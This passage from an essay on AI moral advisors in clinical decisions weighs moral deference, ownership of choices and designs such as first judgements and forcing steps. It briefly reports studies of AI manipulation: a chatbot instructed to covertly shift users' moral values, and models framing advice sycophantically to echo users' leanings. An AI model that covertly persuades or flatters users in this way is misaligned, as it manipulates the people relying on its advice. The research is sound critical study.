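The FDA's test also depends on the software's intended use. If the maker intended the advisor for unhurried consultations, a physician who opened it during an emergency wouldn't change its classification. The FDA treats decision support intended for patients and caregivers as a device, though it chooses not to enforce the rules for some of this software. Software that gives the same advice could therefore be a device if the company made it for the wife, but not if the company made it for the physician.

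A test of strong reliance comes closest to measuring de facto authority, because it is based on what people do with a recommendation. But it would count all 22 physicians who switched, including any whom the advisor had persuaded with good reasons. A test of reviewable basis could show that all 22 were able to check the advisor's reasons, but not whether any of them did so.

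## When a choice made on advice is still one's own

A man and a woman both need the last free bed in intensive care. The man is in more immediate danger, but the recovery room has a spare ventilator and a nurse who could look after him until morning, when another bed will open. The recovery room can't take the woman because she has a contagious infection. Suppose two hospitals face this same case, and at each one an AI moral advisor recommends giving the bed to the woman. Ruth chairs the committee that allocates beds at one hospital, and Martin chairs its counterpart at the other. Both follow the recommendation.

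In each hospital, the man's son asks why his father didn't get the bed. Ruth tells him about the recovery room and the woman's infection. She adds that without the nurse she would have put his father first, because the woman could probably have lasted the night on oxygen. Martin can only tell him that the system recommended the other patient.

Ruth owns her choice and Martin doesn't. People own a choice when it expresses their own judgement of the reasons, so that they can explain it and would have chosen differently if the reasons had been different. Ruth and Martin received the same advice and were equally free to reject it, so the fact that it was only advice can't explain the difference between them.

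### How to tell whether someone owns a choice

The definition suggests two tests. One is whether the chair can explain the choice without mentioning the advisor. This test is weak on its own, because Martin could have repeated the system's reasons. Jones and Schroeter (2014) observe in *Co-deliberation, Joint Decision, and Testimony about Reasons* that accepting on someone's word that an act is wrong because it is unjust seems less clearly problematic than accepting only that it is wrong. If Martin had memorized the system's reasons, he would be in this better position, but he still might not know what to do when they stopped applying.

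The other test is to change a fact while the recommendation stays the same. Suppose the recovery nurse goes home sick at midnight, after the system has made its recommendation, and nobody updates the system. Ruth gives the bed to the man, but Martin gives it to the woman because her name is still on the screen. If someone had updated the system and it had switched to the man, Martin would have switched too, and he would have looked as responsive to the facts as Ruth.

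Requiring an explanation can also be too strict. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* objects to defining moral understanding as the ability to give and follow explanations, partly because this leaves out the importance of first-hand experience. A nurse with thirty years in intensive care might see at once who should have the bed, yet struggle to say why. If a change in the facts would change her mind, it would be harsh to deny that the judgement is hers. The son would still have a right to an answer, but someone else might help her put it into words.

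### Fischer and Ravizza on the process behind a choice

In *Taking Responsibility*, a chapter of their 1998 book, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza connect responsibility with what they call guidance control. A person has guidance control over an act if it comes from her own decision process and that process is "moderately" responsive to reasons. Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, contrasts this with regulative control, the power to do something else instead, which he thinks responsibility doesn't require. The man in Frankfurt's example had guidance control but not regulative control, since a neuroscientist would have stopped him from changing his mind.

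Fischer and Ravizza require more of a responsive person in recognizing reasons than in acting on them. Roughly, the person must be able to recognize reasons in a pattern that makes sense, but need only be capable of acting on some of them. A physician who sees that she ought to call a neurologist but doesn't bother to is therefore still responsible.

The process must also be the person's own. Fischer thinks people make it their own by taking responsibility for it, usually as they grow up. They come to believe that their choices affect the world, and that others may fairly praise or blame them for the results.

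Ruth easily meets both conditions. Whether Martin does depends largely on how one describes his process. If it is "enter the facts and do what the system recommends", it responds well to reasons as long as the system is good and somebody keeps the facts up to date. If it is "choose the name on the screen", it can't respond to the nurse going home. Even then, Martin would presumably have objected if the system had given the bed to someone who had already died, so he does respond to some reasons. The standard is only moderate, and he may well meet it.

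It is less clear that the process is Martin's own. If he sincerely believes that the system makes these decisions and that nobody could fairly blame him for them, on a literal reading he hasn't taken responsibility for the process. It would be odd if this excused him, since the same attitude makes him a bad chair. Fischer and Ravizza could reply that Martin took responsibility long ago for acting on other people's advice, and that following software is the same kind of process.

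If so, Martin is responsible for giving the bed to the woman, even though he doesn't own the choice. Fischer and Ravizza are concerned with owning a process, and someone can own a habit of following advice without having a view about a particular recommendation. Their account is therefore more useful for deciding whether the son may blame Martin than whether the choice was Martin's own.

### Hills on what testimony leaves out

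The central question in the debate about moral deference is whether Martin's lack of a view matters, given that the woman was the right choice. In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell (2012) imagines an app that answers moral questions the way a map app gives directions. Few people mind depending on a phone to find a restaurant, but many feel something is wrong with depending on one to learn whether they may eat meat. Howell thinks this difference would remain even if there were moral experts who knew the objective truth.

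For Howell, whether a person is deferring depends on why they still hold the belief. If Ruth first learned from the system that the woman should have the bed, but now believes it because of the recovery room, she isn't deferring. Howell also considers some deference harmless, such as relying on a specialist about how long the woman could last on oxygen. Letting someone else work out what one's own values imply is more troubling, and adopting a new value on someone's word is the most troubling.

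Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, offers an explanation of what goes wrong. Hills accepts that people can gain moral knowledge by being told, but they don't gain moral understanding this way. Hills describes moral understanding as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why the woman should have the bed can follow an explanation and give one in her own words. She can also work out the verdict from the reasons, and the reasons from the verdict, both in this case and in a similar one. These abilities take practice, like swimming, so a recommendation can't supply them.

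On Hills's view, Martin's act was right but not morally worthy, because morally worthy action means doing the right thing for the right reasons. Martin chose the woman because the system recommended her, and that isn't what made her the right choice. The shopkeeper in Kant's example, who gives customers the correct change only out of self-interest, also does the right thing for the wrong reason, though Martin's motives may be much better.

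The philosopher Julia Markovits disagrees. A patient who takes a medicine because a doctor recommends it has a good reason for taking it, so perhaps Martin also had a good reason to follow a reliable advisor. Hills replies that this makes it hard to explain what the expert has that the person following the advice lacks. Hills seems right about the two chairs. Martin may have had a good reason, but it was about the system, whereas Ruth's reasons were about the patients.

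*Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* raises a different objection, that testimony can produce understanding if it is cooperative rather than deferential. The disagreement may partly be about what to call testimony, since Hills does not object to people discussing a moral problem and critically assessing the advice they get.

### Enoch on the risk to other people

In *A defense of moral deference*, Enoch (2014) starts from the interests of the people whom a bad decision would wrong. He holds that everyone has a duty to minimize the risk of acting wrongly, at least when other things are equal. This duty can require deferring to someone who is more likely to judge correctly.

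In the earlier example, the imaginary consultant judges 80 cases in 100 correctly and the physician judges 60. If the physician insists on deciding for herself, 20 more patients in every 100 get the wrong decision. She gets the practice that Hills thinks moral understanding requires, while those patients suffer the consequences. In *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, Knutzen criticizes both sides of the debate but finds this argument especially compelling, and agrees that refusing to defer can be reckless.

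Enoch grants that moral deference seems "fishy". In *Moral Deference*, a summary of the argument, he traces the unease to the emotions that often accompany moral judgements. We feel compassion for a man, for example, because he is struggling to breathe, not because leaving him without help would be wrong. A chair who knows only that one patient should have the bed knows nothing that would prompt compassion.

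Enoch's argument applies only if the decider can tell who is more reliable. This is hard in ethics, because checking a moral advisor's record seems to require knowing the answers already. Howell replies that a person can check the advisor on questions she is able to judge and then rely on it for others, and that she can accept other people's word that it is reliable. Hills adds that the advisor only needs to be right about the question at hand. These replies are more convincing for an experienced colleague than for an AI system, which might handle familiar cases well and then fail on an unfamiliar one for no obvious reason.

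Deferring to machines may also pose a deeper problem. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow et al., 2025) argues that if machines can't be held responsible for their outputs, this also affects when those outputs can serve as reasons for belief. But nobody can hold a thermometer responsible either, and people reasonably believe its readings. Enoch could likewise treat an AI's recommendation as evidence of what is right, provided someone had shown it to be good evidence.

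### Advice as one reason among others

A decider can give an advisor's word some weight without deferring to it completely. Landes and colleagues, who ran the laptop experiments, call deference partial when the advisor's word is one of several reasons for a belief. Ruth might lean towards the woman because of the recovery room and become more confident when she learns that the system agrees. Her choice would still be mostly her own, because she would still change her mind if the nurse left. If she had been evenly torn and the recommendation had broken the tie, the choice would be less her own.

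Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, defends a similar view of AI systems that outperform human experts. Lange rejects the idea, familiar from Raz, that a reliable authority's verdict should replace the user's own reasons. One of his worries is that AI systems show no hesitation or self-doubt, so users get little warning of a mistake. He therefore wants users to treat the output as a contributory reason, and to withhold or reconsider their deference in four situations:

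- the question lies outside the area for which someone has validated the system;
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable person or AI disagrees;
- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

Under Lange's rule, a user who finds none of the four problems should defer to the system, which makes the view less moderate than it sounds. But in ethics, at least one of the problems will usually apply. Nobody has validated an AI moral advisor against known moral truths, another model will often disagree, and people at the bedside usually know something that nobody told the system. The rule would therefore permit much more deference about how to read a scan than about who should get a hospital bed.

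Knutzen's middle position depends on timing. Suppose a student accepts a moral conclusion because his professor endorses it, then thinks hard about it and comes to see the reasons. That seems much better than if he were still citing the professor years later. If the conclusion were a fact about arctic foxes, nobody would mind if he kept citing the professor. Knutzen concludes that there is a general presumption against moral deference, which urgency can override, and that people who defer should usually return to the question when they can.

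Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, apply the debate to the design of AI moral advisors. They distinguish between learning from an authority and learning by inspiration. A man who notices rain can tell his friend that it is raining, in which case her knowledge depends on his reliability, or he can point to the window and let her see for herself. Inspiration can work even when the speaker isn't serious. In another of their examples, a colleague makes the usual joke that a researcher has messed up her statistics, and she thinks back over her draft and finds that she has.

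An "authority machine", in their terms, produces moral advice for people to follow as given, while an "inspiration machine" helps them make up their own minds. The wording of the advice doesn't determine which kind it is. A question like "Are you sure the man should have the bed?" can work as an instruction, and people can treat a flat recommendation as something to argue with. The system that Martin used as an authority could therefore have been an inspiration for Ruth. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai prefer inspiration because people who depend on an authority may lose their moral skills, and would be no better at deciding without the machine. They also cite the philosopher Iskra Fileva's argument that people who leave moral thinking to others free-ride on the community's effort to get morality right.

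They say explicitly that they care whether users become better moral agents, not whether following the advice leads to the right act. That is a reasonable aim for a tool meant to improve people's character, but the man waiting for a bed cares more about whether the decision is right. Inspiration also works only if the chair can see what the advisor points out. Because the advisor still chooses what to point out, it might inspire Ruth to reach a judgement that a different selection of true facts would have reversed, so she could pass both tests of ownership and still have been steered.

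### Hard cases

Some people defer only after checking the advisor carefully. Suppose a chair spends months comparing the system's recommendations with her own judgement and her colleagues' on past cases, and finds very few that she would call mistakes. She then follows it in a case that baffles her. She owns the decision to rely on the system, because she can explain it and would stop if the record got worse. But she doesn't own the choice between the two patients, because she can't tell the son why his father wasn't chosen, only why she trusts the system. Enoch's argument supports what she did, while on Hills's view her act still isn't morally worthy. She also checked the system only on cases that she could judge, and she can't judge this one.

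In an emergency there may be no time to check advice. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, describe a transplant surgeon who was woken at 3 a.m. by a call about a donor kidney and had a few minutes to decide which of his patients would receive it. Even Howell, who finds moral deference troubling, thinks normal people should defer when the matter is urgent and the consequences of inaction would be dire. If the surgeon had followed an advisor's recommendation, Knutzen would probably want him to think the case through later. That couldn't make the original choice his own, because his judgement of the patients had played no part in it, but it could prepare him to use his own judgement in the next case.

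Bias creates a different difficulty, because a biased person can pass both tests. Hills discusses the philosopher Karen Jones's example of Peter, who opposes sexism and racism but is bad at spotting the subtler kinds. Jones thinks he should believe women who tell him that someone is sexist, even when he can't see why. Similarly, a chair's past decisions might show that he gives too little priority to patients whose illness comes from drinking. He might explain his choices fluently, and change them if the drinking turned out to be a mistake in the record, but his bias would still leave those patients worse off.

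This chair has good reason to defer, and Hills agrees that people with badly biased judgement may need to. But he needs an advisor that doesn't share his bias. A system trained on the hospital's past decisions might have learned the bias from him. The advisor Giubilini and Savulescu proposed, which applies the user's own principles, might treat the bias as one of his values.

A chair might also reject good advice merely to feel independent. The system recommends giving the bed to the woman, and the chair finds nothing wrong with the argument, but she chooses the man because she doesn't want to be a rubber stamp. If the system had recommended the man, she would have chosen the woman. Her choice depends on the advice as completely as Martin's does, only in reverse, and her reason has nothing to do with either patient. The blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) grants that testimony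 provides at best knowledge rather than understanding, but says there is no reason to think that people would understand more by disregarding reliable advice. The chair could have been independent by looking for a consideration the system had missed, and following the recommendation if she found none.

### When ownership and the patient's interest conflict

The biased chair owns a bad decision and Martin doesn't own a good one, so ownership and a good outcome can each occur without the other. Philosophers disagree about which should take priority when the two conflict.

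Hills would let people with poor judgement defer to advice, even if the choice is then less their own. She compares them to someone who can't stop at one glass of wine and so shouldn't try to copy a person who can. In her view, others should practice using their own judgement, perhaps with advice. This presumably means accepting some mistakes that deference would have prevented. Enoch would let people defer whenever another judge is more reliable and other things are equal. Knutzen would let them defer when a decision is urgent, but would expect them to do the thinking afterwards.

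Susienka (2026) argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that when a decision affects someone's life or liberty, respect for that person's dignity requires a human being who appreciates what is at stake and takes the decision on as their own. This holds even if experts agree that an AI's verdict is correct. By this standard, Martin may have failed the man even though the bed went to the right patient. Susienka is mainly concerned with decisions that allow some time, such as a prison sentence or a refusal to pay for life-saving treatment, so the argument fits the ventilator dispute better than the case of the surgeon who has a few minutes to decide at 3 a.m.

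The man has an interest in dealing with someone who has thought about him, but he has a much larger interest in surviving. If there were good evidence that following the system saved more people, he would have little reason to prefer a chair who took responsibility for her mistakes. Such evidence can exist for medical predictions, like how long the woman could last on oxygen, but it is scarce for moral questions. A chair can therefore often serve patients best by relying on a well-tested system for the predictions and weighing the patients' claims herself. When reasonable people disagree about those claims, there is no agreed better answer that she would miss by deciding herself. The man is also safer with a chair who knows why he didn't get the bed, because she can reconsider if circumstances change, for example if the recovery nurse goes home sick at midnight.

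## Designs meant to keep the choice with the human

Martin gave the bed to the woman because her name was on the screen, and reminding him that the decision was his would probably not have changed that. A hospital could instead change when he sees the recommendation, what the system shows him, or what he has to do before acting on it. Researchers have tested several such designs, though mostly on questions that have right answers. The designs also address different causes of deference, since a chair may defer because he has no view of his own or because he is afraid to defend the one he has, and these problems need different help.

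### Deciding first, then consulting

In the simplest design, the decider records a judgement before seeing the advice. This should help people who would otherwise adopt the first opinion they read. It also gives the hospital the first judgements it needs to calculate a switch rate.

In *What Should (A)I Do?*, a dissertation at the University of Regensburg, Wolff (2026) tested how well first judgements hold up against advice. In the last of its four studies, 356 people chose an option in four dilemmas, including the bridge version of the trolley problem and an everyday choice about helping a neighbor. They then read two sentences of advice attributed to either ChatGPT or an earlier participant, and said how likely they were to choose the same option again. When the advice opposed their choice, they switched in 36 of 275 cases if it supposedly came from ChatGPT and in 49 of 294 if it supposedly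 came from a person, a difference that wasn't significant.

Some of these people might have switched anyway, since a few changed their minds even after advice that agreed with them. In the everyday dilemmas, Wolff's model estimates that 93% of people who first chose selfishly kept their choice after supportive advice, compared with 76% after opposing advice. Generous choices were much more stable, at 97% after supportive advice and 95% after opposing advice.

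Committing to an answer before seeing the advice seems to offer some protection against its influence. In the bridge dilemma, 134 people received advice that opposed their first choice. Of the 31 who had chosen to push the stranger, 10 switched to refusing, and of the 103 who had refused, 5 switched to pushing. Assuming nobody abandons a choice that the advice supports, about 27% of such a group would end up pushing if everyone were advised to push, and 16% if everyone were advised not to. This 11-point gap is much smaller than the 38-point gap that Krügel and colleagues first found among people who hadn't given an answer before the advice. The participants and the wording differed, so this is only a rough comparison.

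The analysis doesn't support Wolff's further conclusion that people's ratings moved towards the advice even when their choice didn't change. It covered only advice that opposed participants' first choices, so everyone advised to push had first refused to, and the average ratings mostly reflect those first choices. Participants also gave no rating before the advice, so the study couldn't measure whether their ratings moved.

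First judgements were less stable in *Robots in the moral loop*. During a course, 62 US military cadets worked with an assistant for three months. The assistant was a talking robot for 41 cadets and a human for the other 21. The cadets then considered an imaginary war and chose among five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians. After they recorded a choice, the assistant recommended minimizing total deaths, which favored sacrificing the civilians. Thirty cadets changed their answer. The assistant then recommended minimizing civilian deaths, and 28 of those 30 changed again. Sixteen of the 30 ended with their original choice. The robot and the human had nearly the same influence.

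The researchers call this a "moral rebound", in which people reassert their own values after being swayed. But the cadets may just have followed the latest advice, an explanation that fits the figures at least as well. Everyone who changed after the second recommendation moved towards it, including some who had resisted the first. Of the 20 or so cadets whose final judgement differed from their first, all but one became more protective of civilians. Every cadet received the two recommendations in the same order, so the study can't separate the two explanations. Recording a first judgement didn't prevent any of these changes, though they couldn't have been detected without it.

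Making a first judgement also doesn't protect people from a chatbot instructed to persuade them. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated moral scenarios, then discussed four of them with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgements and four with a control chatbot. The persuasive chatbot produced large shifts, which were even larger two weeks later, while the control produced none. Participants didn't notice the attempt to persuade them and found both chatbots equally convincing.

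The person deciding should also avoid telling the AI their first judgement. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), an experiment in which 1,500 people made choices commonly studied in economics, found that the model framed its advice to favor whatever the person was already inclined to do. A physician who begins by typing "I think we should withdraw treatment" may get advice that repeats her opinion with better arguments.

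Deciding first takes only a few minutes, but a busy physician may write down anything to get to the next screen. People may also defend a poor first answer because they have committed to it. The chair who gave too little priority to patients whose illness came from drinking would record that biased judgement and might then be less willing to change it.

### Showing both sides at once

The cadets seemed to follow each recommendation as it arrived, so the cadet study proposes showing people the competing values at the same time. This should weaken the influence of a single opinion and could reveal considerations the decider had missed. The study didn't test such a display, but Wolff's third study comes close.

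In that study, participants saw advice from an AI and from a human side by side. When the two agreed, people tended to follow them. In the sacrificial dilemmas, for example, joint advice to sacrifice one person for the greater good multiplied the odds of choosing that option by about eight. When the advisers disagreed, participants followed each about half the time. They tended to side with the adviser they rated as more helpful, though Wolff acknowledges that they may have found an adviser helpful because it agreed with them.

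Conflicting recommendations therefore seem to prevent either adviser from determining people's choices, but what does determine them is less clear. People may have weighed the arguments, or they may have ignored both advisers and gone with their first reaction. A physician who asked for help because she was evenly torn could still be undecided after reading an excellent presentation of both sides.

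The system also determines which options are presented as sides. In the ventilator case, a display with one column for continuing and one for withdrawing would omit the option of continuing for two weeks and then reassessing. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) similarly objects that designs that delay the machine's recommendation still explain only the option the machine favors. It proposes "hypothesis-driven" support instead, in which the machine helps people assess the options they are considering. The physician could enter the two-week option herself and ask what counts for and against it. This gives her more control but also more work, and she may have turned to the machine to save effort.

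### Questions and options in place of a verdict

An adviser can also withhold a verdict and help the decider reach their own, so that a deferential person has no recommendation to follow. Human ethics consultants have worked this way for years, and *Is there a need for a clear advice?* shows how often this approach was enough at the university hospital in Aachen, Germany.

The Aachen service begins every case with a meeting in which a consultant helps the people involved clarify the problem or settle their dispute. The consultant makes a recommendation only if someone asks for one or if the group agrees on a clearly unethical plan. No group agreed on such a plan in the 11 years the study covers. Of the 236 consultations with a documented outcome, 105 (44%) ended without a recommendation.

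Physicians were the most likely to want a recommendation. Of the consultations they requested, 62% ended with one, compared with 26% of those requested by someone else. The share was 72% when no relatives attended and 47% when they did. Urgency made no significant difference, which is surprising because a recommendation is presumably faster than another meeting.

Wards that held regular ethics rounds, in which the whole team discussed the ethics of each patient's care, also asked for recommendations less often (43% against 63%). The researchers suggest that the rounds may build people's confidence in their own moral judgement. If so, rounds would address a cause of deference that changing the software can't. However, the neurology and pediatric wards had no rounds, and their cases may have been harder.

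These figures show that many people who ask for ethical help can manage without a verdict, but not that the resulting decisions were better or that the consultants had less influence. A consultant's questions can direct attention to the man's wishes ("What would he have said about this?") or to his suffering ("Is he in pain?").

Frush and Curlin object when consultants are reluctant to give their judgement. They argue that a consultant who only helps people reach their own decision no longer distinguishes a freely made decision from a good one. In their view, a consultant should aim at the patient's health, as a physician does, and say which decisions are reasonable. They also think nobody can keep personal convictions out of professional work, so a show of neutrality hides the consultant's views without removing their influence.

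Frush and Curlin think a consultant should explain the reasons for a recommendation, present the counter-arguments fairly and respect the limits of the role, without issuing orders. The patient may still refuse. This seems better than disguising a recommendation as a series of questions, because people can argue with an open recommendation. But health is an uncertain guide in the ventilator case, where the dispute is about how far to pursue it, and Frush and Curlin accept that reasonable people disagree about that. Their argument also relies on the consultant's honesty, courage and practical wisdom, which a hospital can't assume a chatbot has.

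A sensible compromise is to begin with questions and give a recommendation on request, as Aachen does. Most physicians who asked for a consultation there ended up with a recommendation, so many people making decisions this way would still receive one.

### What developers tell their models to do

AI companies face the same choice when they write rules for their models. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks the model to offer balanced perspectives where relevant, to be wary of promoting its own views, and to encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude. One reason given is that a model that nudges millions of people towards its opinions could affect society far more than one person could. But the constitution also criticizes deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy, which leaves room for the kind of candor that Frush and Curlin want.

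The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec was more reserved. It told models to generally answer moral questions with relevant context, such as laws, social norms and differing cultural views, without taking a stance, except on clear-cut wrongs, which they should plainly call wrong. The ventilator dispute isn't clear-cut, so a model following this rule would normally have given the physician considerations but no recommendation.

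Such rules describe what a company wants, but models don't always comply. Sharma and colleagues studied Claude conversations from December 2025, shortly before the constitution appeared, and found a group in which the model acted as a moral arbiter on matters such as spending, dating and careers. These conversations ran from about ten exchanges to more than 200. Users often asked whether what they were doing was okay. Claude told them what they "should" and "must" do without directing them back to their own values, and they replied with phrases such as "I'll do it". A rule that favors independent thinking is hardest to follow with users like these, who repeatedly ask for a verdict and may be disappointed by a question.

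### Forced pauses and effortful steps

People may defer to advice because checking it takes effort. Some designs add steps that try to make people think before they can accept the advice, which researchers call cognitive forcing functions. Clinicians used them before AI designers did, for example in checklists and "time-outs" before a diagnosis.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three designs with 199 online workers. Participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong. Before seeing the AI's suggestion, some participants had to click a button, some had to give their own answer, and some had to wait 30 seconds. Others saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately.

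When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its suggestion chose the correct ingredient to remove 8% of the time, compared with 27% for those who faced a forcing step and 49% for those working without AI. The forcing steps therefore reduced the harm from bad advice but didn't eliminate it. Results for the three steps didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show whether answering first works better than a simple delay.

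The forcing steps made almost no difference to accuracy across good and bad suggestions combined (57% against 56%). People did better with bad suggestions, so they must have done slightly worse with good ones. The published averages imply a fall from about 72% to 67%, though a gap that small could be chance. A designer can measure this tradeoff in a carbohydrate task and work out whether it is worthwhile. A forced pause might also make people reject good moral advice more often, but nobody could count how often that happened.

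Participants found the forcing designs more complex. When the AI's suggestion was bad, they tended to perform worse with the designs they liked and trusted more. A company that picks its design by customer satisfaction may therefore end up with one that encourages people to defer to the AI. The forcing designs gave more help to people who enjoy effortful thinking than to people who don't, although the second group presumably needs more help.

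Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment on psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, with 373 participants, in which three forcing steps failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. The failure was clearest among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports more success with 214 people who used AI for writing tasks. Before accepting a draft, some participants answered questions about the assumptions behind the AI's plan, others considered "what if" questions about changing a step in the plan, and a third group did both. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and didn't make the work more demanding, though participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful. Doing both seemed no better than answering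 the questions about assumptions alone, and possibly worse.

None of these experiments involved a moral question. Still, a question about assumptions should transfer fairly well to the ventilator case, where the recommendation to withdraw was based on the assumption that nobody recovers after three weeks. A compulsory wait seems less promising, because a physician could spend the 30 seconds thinking about something else, and between two emergencies she may not have 30 seconds.

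### Reasons for accepting as well as rejecting

The AMA asks physicians to explain their decision only when they reject the AI's advice. A two-sided duty would require a written reason for either decision. The physician who withdrew the ventilator against his own judgement would then no longer avoid paperwork by agreeing. He could still withdraw it, but he would have to write in the chart that withdrawal was right, which he didn't believe, instead of just keeping quiet.

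This design wouldn't remove his fear of the hospital's lawyers. It also helps less when people have deferred without noticing, as the cadets' explanations illustrate. The cadets were asked to explain their answer after each recommendation, whether or not they had changed it. After the assistant recommended minimizing total deaths, 49% of cadets appealed to the number of lives saved and 33% to the protection of civilians. After it recommended the opposite, those figures were 22% and 57%. No more than 8% of the explanations after either recommendation said that the cadet was simply following the assistant.

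The researchers take this last figure as evidence that the cadets weren't obeying unthinkingly. They may be right, since each recommendation could have drawn attention to a value the cadets already held. But the explanations changed along with the recommendations. Someone who read only the final explanations would have seen sensible reasons for protecting civilians and no sign of the assistant's influence.

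A written reason is more informative if the decider also wrote one before seeing the advice, because a reviewer can compare the two. If the second note contains a new fact, such as the family doctor's recollection, the decider was probably persuaded by it. If only the conclusion has changed, the decider may have deferred to the recommendation. The form could also include a question about which fact would have led to the opposite decision. Ruth could have answered immediately by mentioning the recovery nurse, while Martin would have had to think about the patients for the first time.

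The rule adds paperwork to a job that already has plenty. If the hospital requires a paragraph for every recommendation, physicians will soon reuse a standard one, which a chatbot can write for them. They would find the rule easier to take seriously if it applied only to decisions that are hard to reverse.

### Stated uncertainty and the case against

Confident advice may discourage people from looking further, so an adviser could state how sure it is. In the carbohydrate experiment, Buçinca and colleagues tested a version that displayed the AI's confidence whenever the AI was uncertain. People who saw this version did no better than those who saw only the suggestion and its explanation. General disclaimers have the same weakness, as *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found for flattering chatbots.

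On a moral question, the adviser could say what its conclusion depends on instead of saying "I am 70% confident," which gives the physician nothing to check. For example, it could say, "I recommend withdrawal, but I would recommend continuing if a second examination showed any response." The physician could then check for a response by examining the patient again.

The adviser could also present the strongest case against its own recommendation, as Frush and Curlin want human consultants to do. A fluent argument for one side can sound conclusive until someone hears the other. Venerina and colleagues worry that an AI's reasons can create an illusion of understanding, and an opposing argument might expose that illusion.

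Nearly all the cadets who followed the first recommendation changed their minds again after the second, which is indirect evidence that opposing arguments have an effect. But if people tend to follow whatever they read last, an adviser that ends with the case against its recommendation could push them the other way. Presenting both arguments together would reduce this risk. The decider also depends on the adviser to argue the other side well. A weak opposing case could make the recommendation more persuasive, because the decider would think she had already considered the alternative.

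### A patient without family

Suppose a man of about 60 collapses at a bus station and a passer-by restarts his heart. Three weeks later he is still unconscious and on a ventilator. The hospital knows his name and that he sometimes slept at a shelter, but has searched for relatives and friends and found none. Nadia, the physician in charge, must decide whether to withdraw treatment. (Some places require a guardian, a committee or a court to be involved, but suppose the decision here is hers.) There is no one who can describe his wishes or who will ask her to justify her decision afterwards.

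Her hospital has an AI moral advisor that combines several of these designs:

1. **A first judgement.** In a note that the advisor can't read, Nadia writes that she leans towards withdrawal. The neurologist expects severe disability, and nobody has said that the man would want to live that way. She adds that evidence of his wishes could change her mind. This gives her a baseline. It also shows her that one of her two reasons is only an absence of information.
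2. **Questions.** The advisor gives no verdict yet. It asks who has spoken to the man in the past year, and whether she would decide differently if he had a daughter in the waiting room. A social worker calls the shelter. An employee there remembers that the man had a mild stroke in the spring, worked hard to walk again, and said he would do it all over if he had to. This adds a fact that neither Nadia nor the advisor had.
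3. **Both sides.** The advisor sets out the considerations for withdrawing, for continuing indefinitely, and for continuing for two weeks and then reassessing. This adds an option that Nadia hadn't considered.
4. **One effortful step.** Nadia has to name the main assumption behind the option she favors. She writes that withdrawal assumes the prognosis is settled, and calls the neurologist, who says that another examination in ten days would be more reliable. This checks the part of the question that has an answer key. The hospital uses only one such step because Ghosh and colleagues found that adding a second might not help.
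5. **A recommendation on request.** Nadia is still unsure and asks what the advisor would do. It recommends the two-week trial and says that a poor result at the second examination would reverse its view. Beside this it puts the best case against. The man can't agree to two more weeks of invasive treatment, and a remark about recovering from a mild stroke says little about living with a severe disability. Nadia now has an answer, along with good reasons to reject it.
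6. **Written reasons and a reader.** The man is stable, so Nadia waits until morning. She then decides on the trial and writes down why, as she would have had to do if she had chosen withdrawal. A colleague from another ward compares this with her first note and asks what changed. Nadia mentions the shelter employee and the second examination. The colleague adds someone who can ask the questions that a family would have asked.

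Nobody has tested this sequence as a whole. It took Nadia an evening and used some of three other people's time. A hospital could spare that time for a decision like this one, but not for every decision. If the man's condition had suddenly worsened that night, Nadia would have had time for only the first note and perhaps one phone call, and her colleague could have reviewed the decision only afterwards.

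The sequence also depends heavily on which questions the advisor asks in the second step. If the advisor had asked whether the man was suffering instead of who had spoken to him, the social worker might never have called the shelter. Nadia might then have chosen withdrawal and written down reasons that her colleague would have found convincing.
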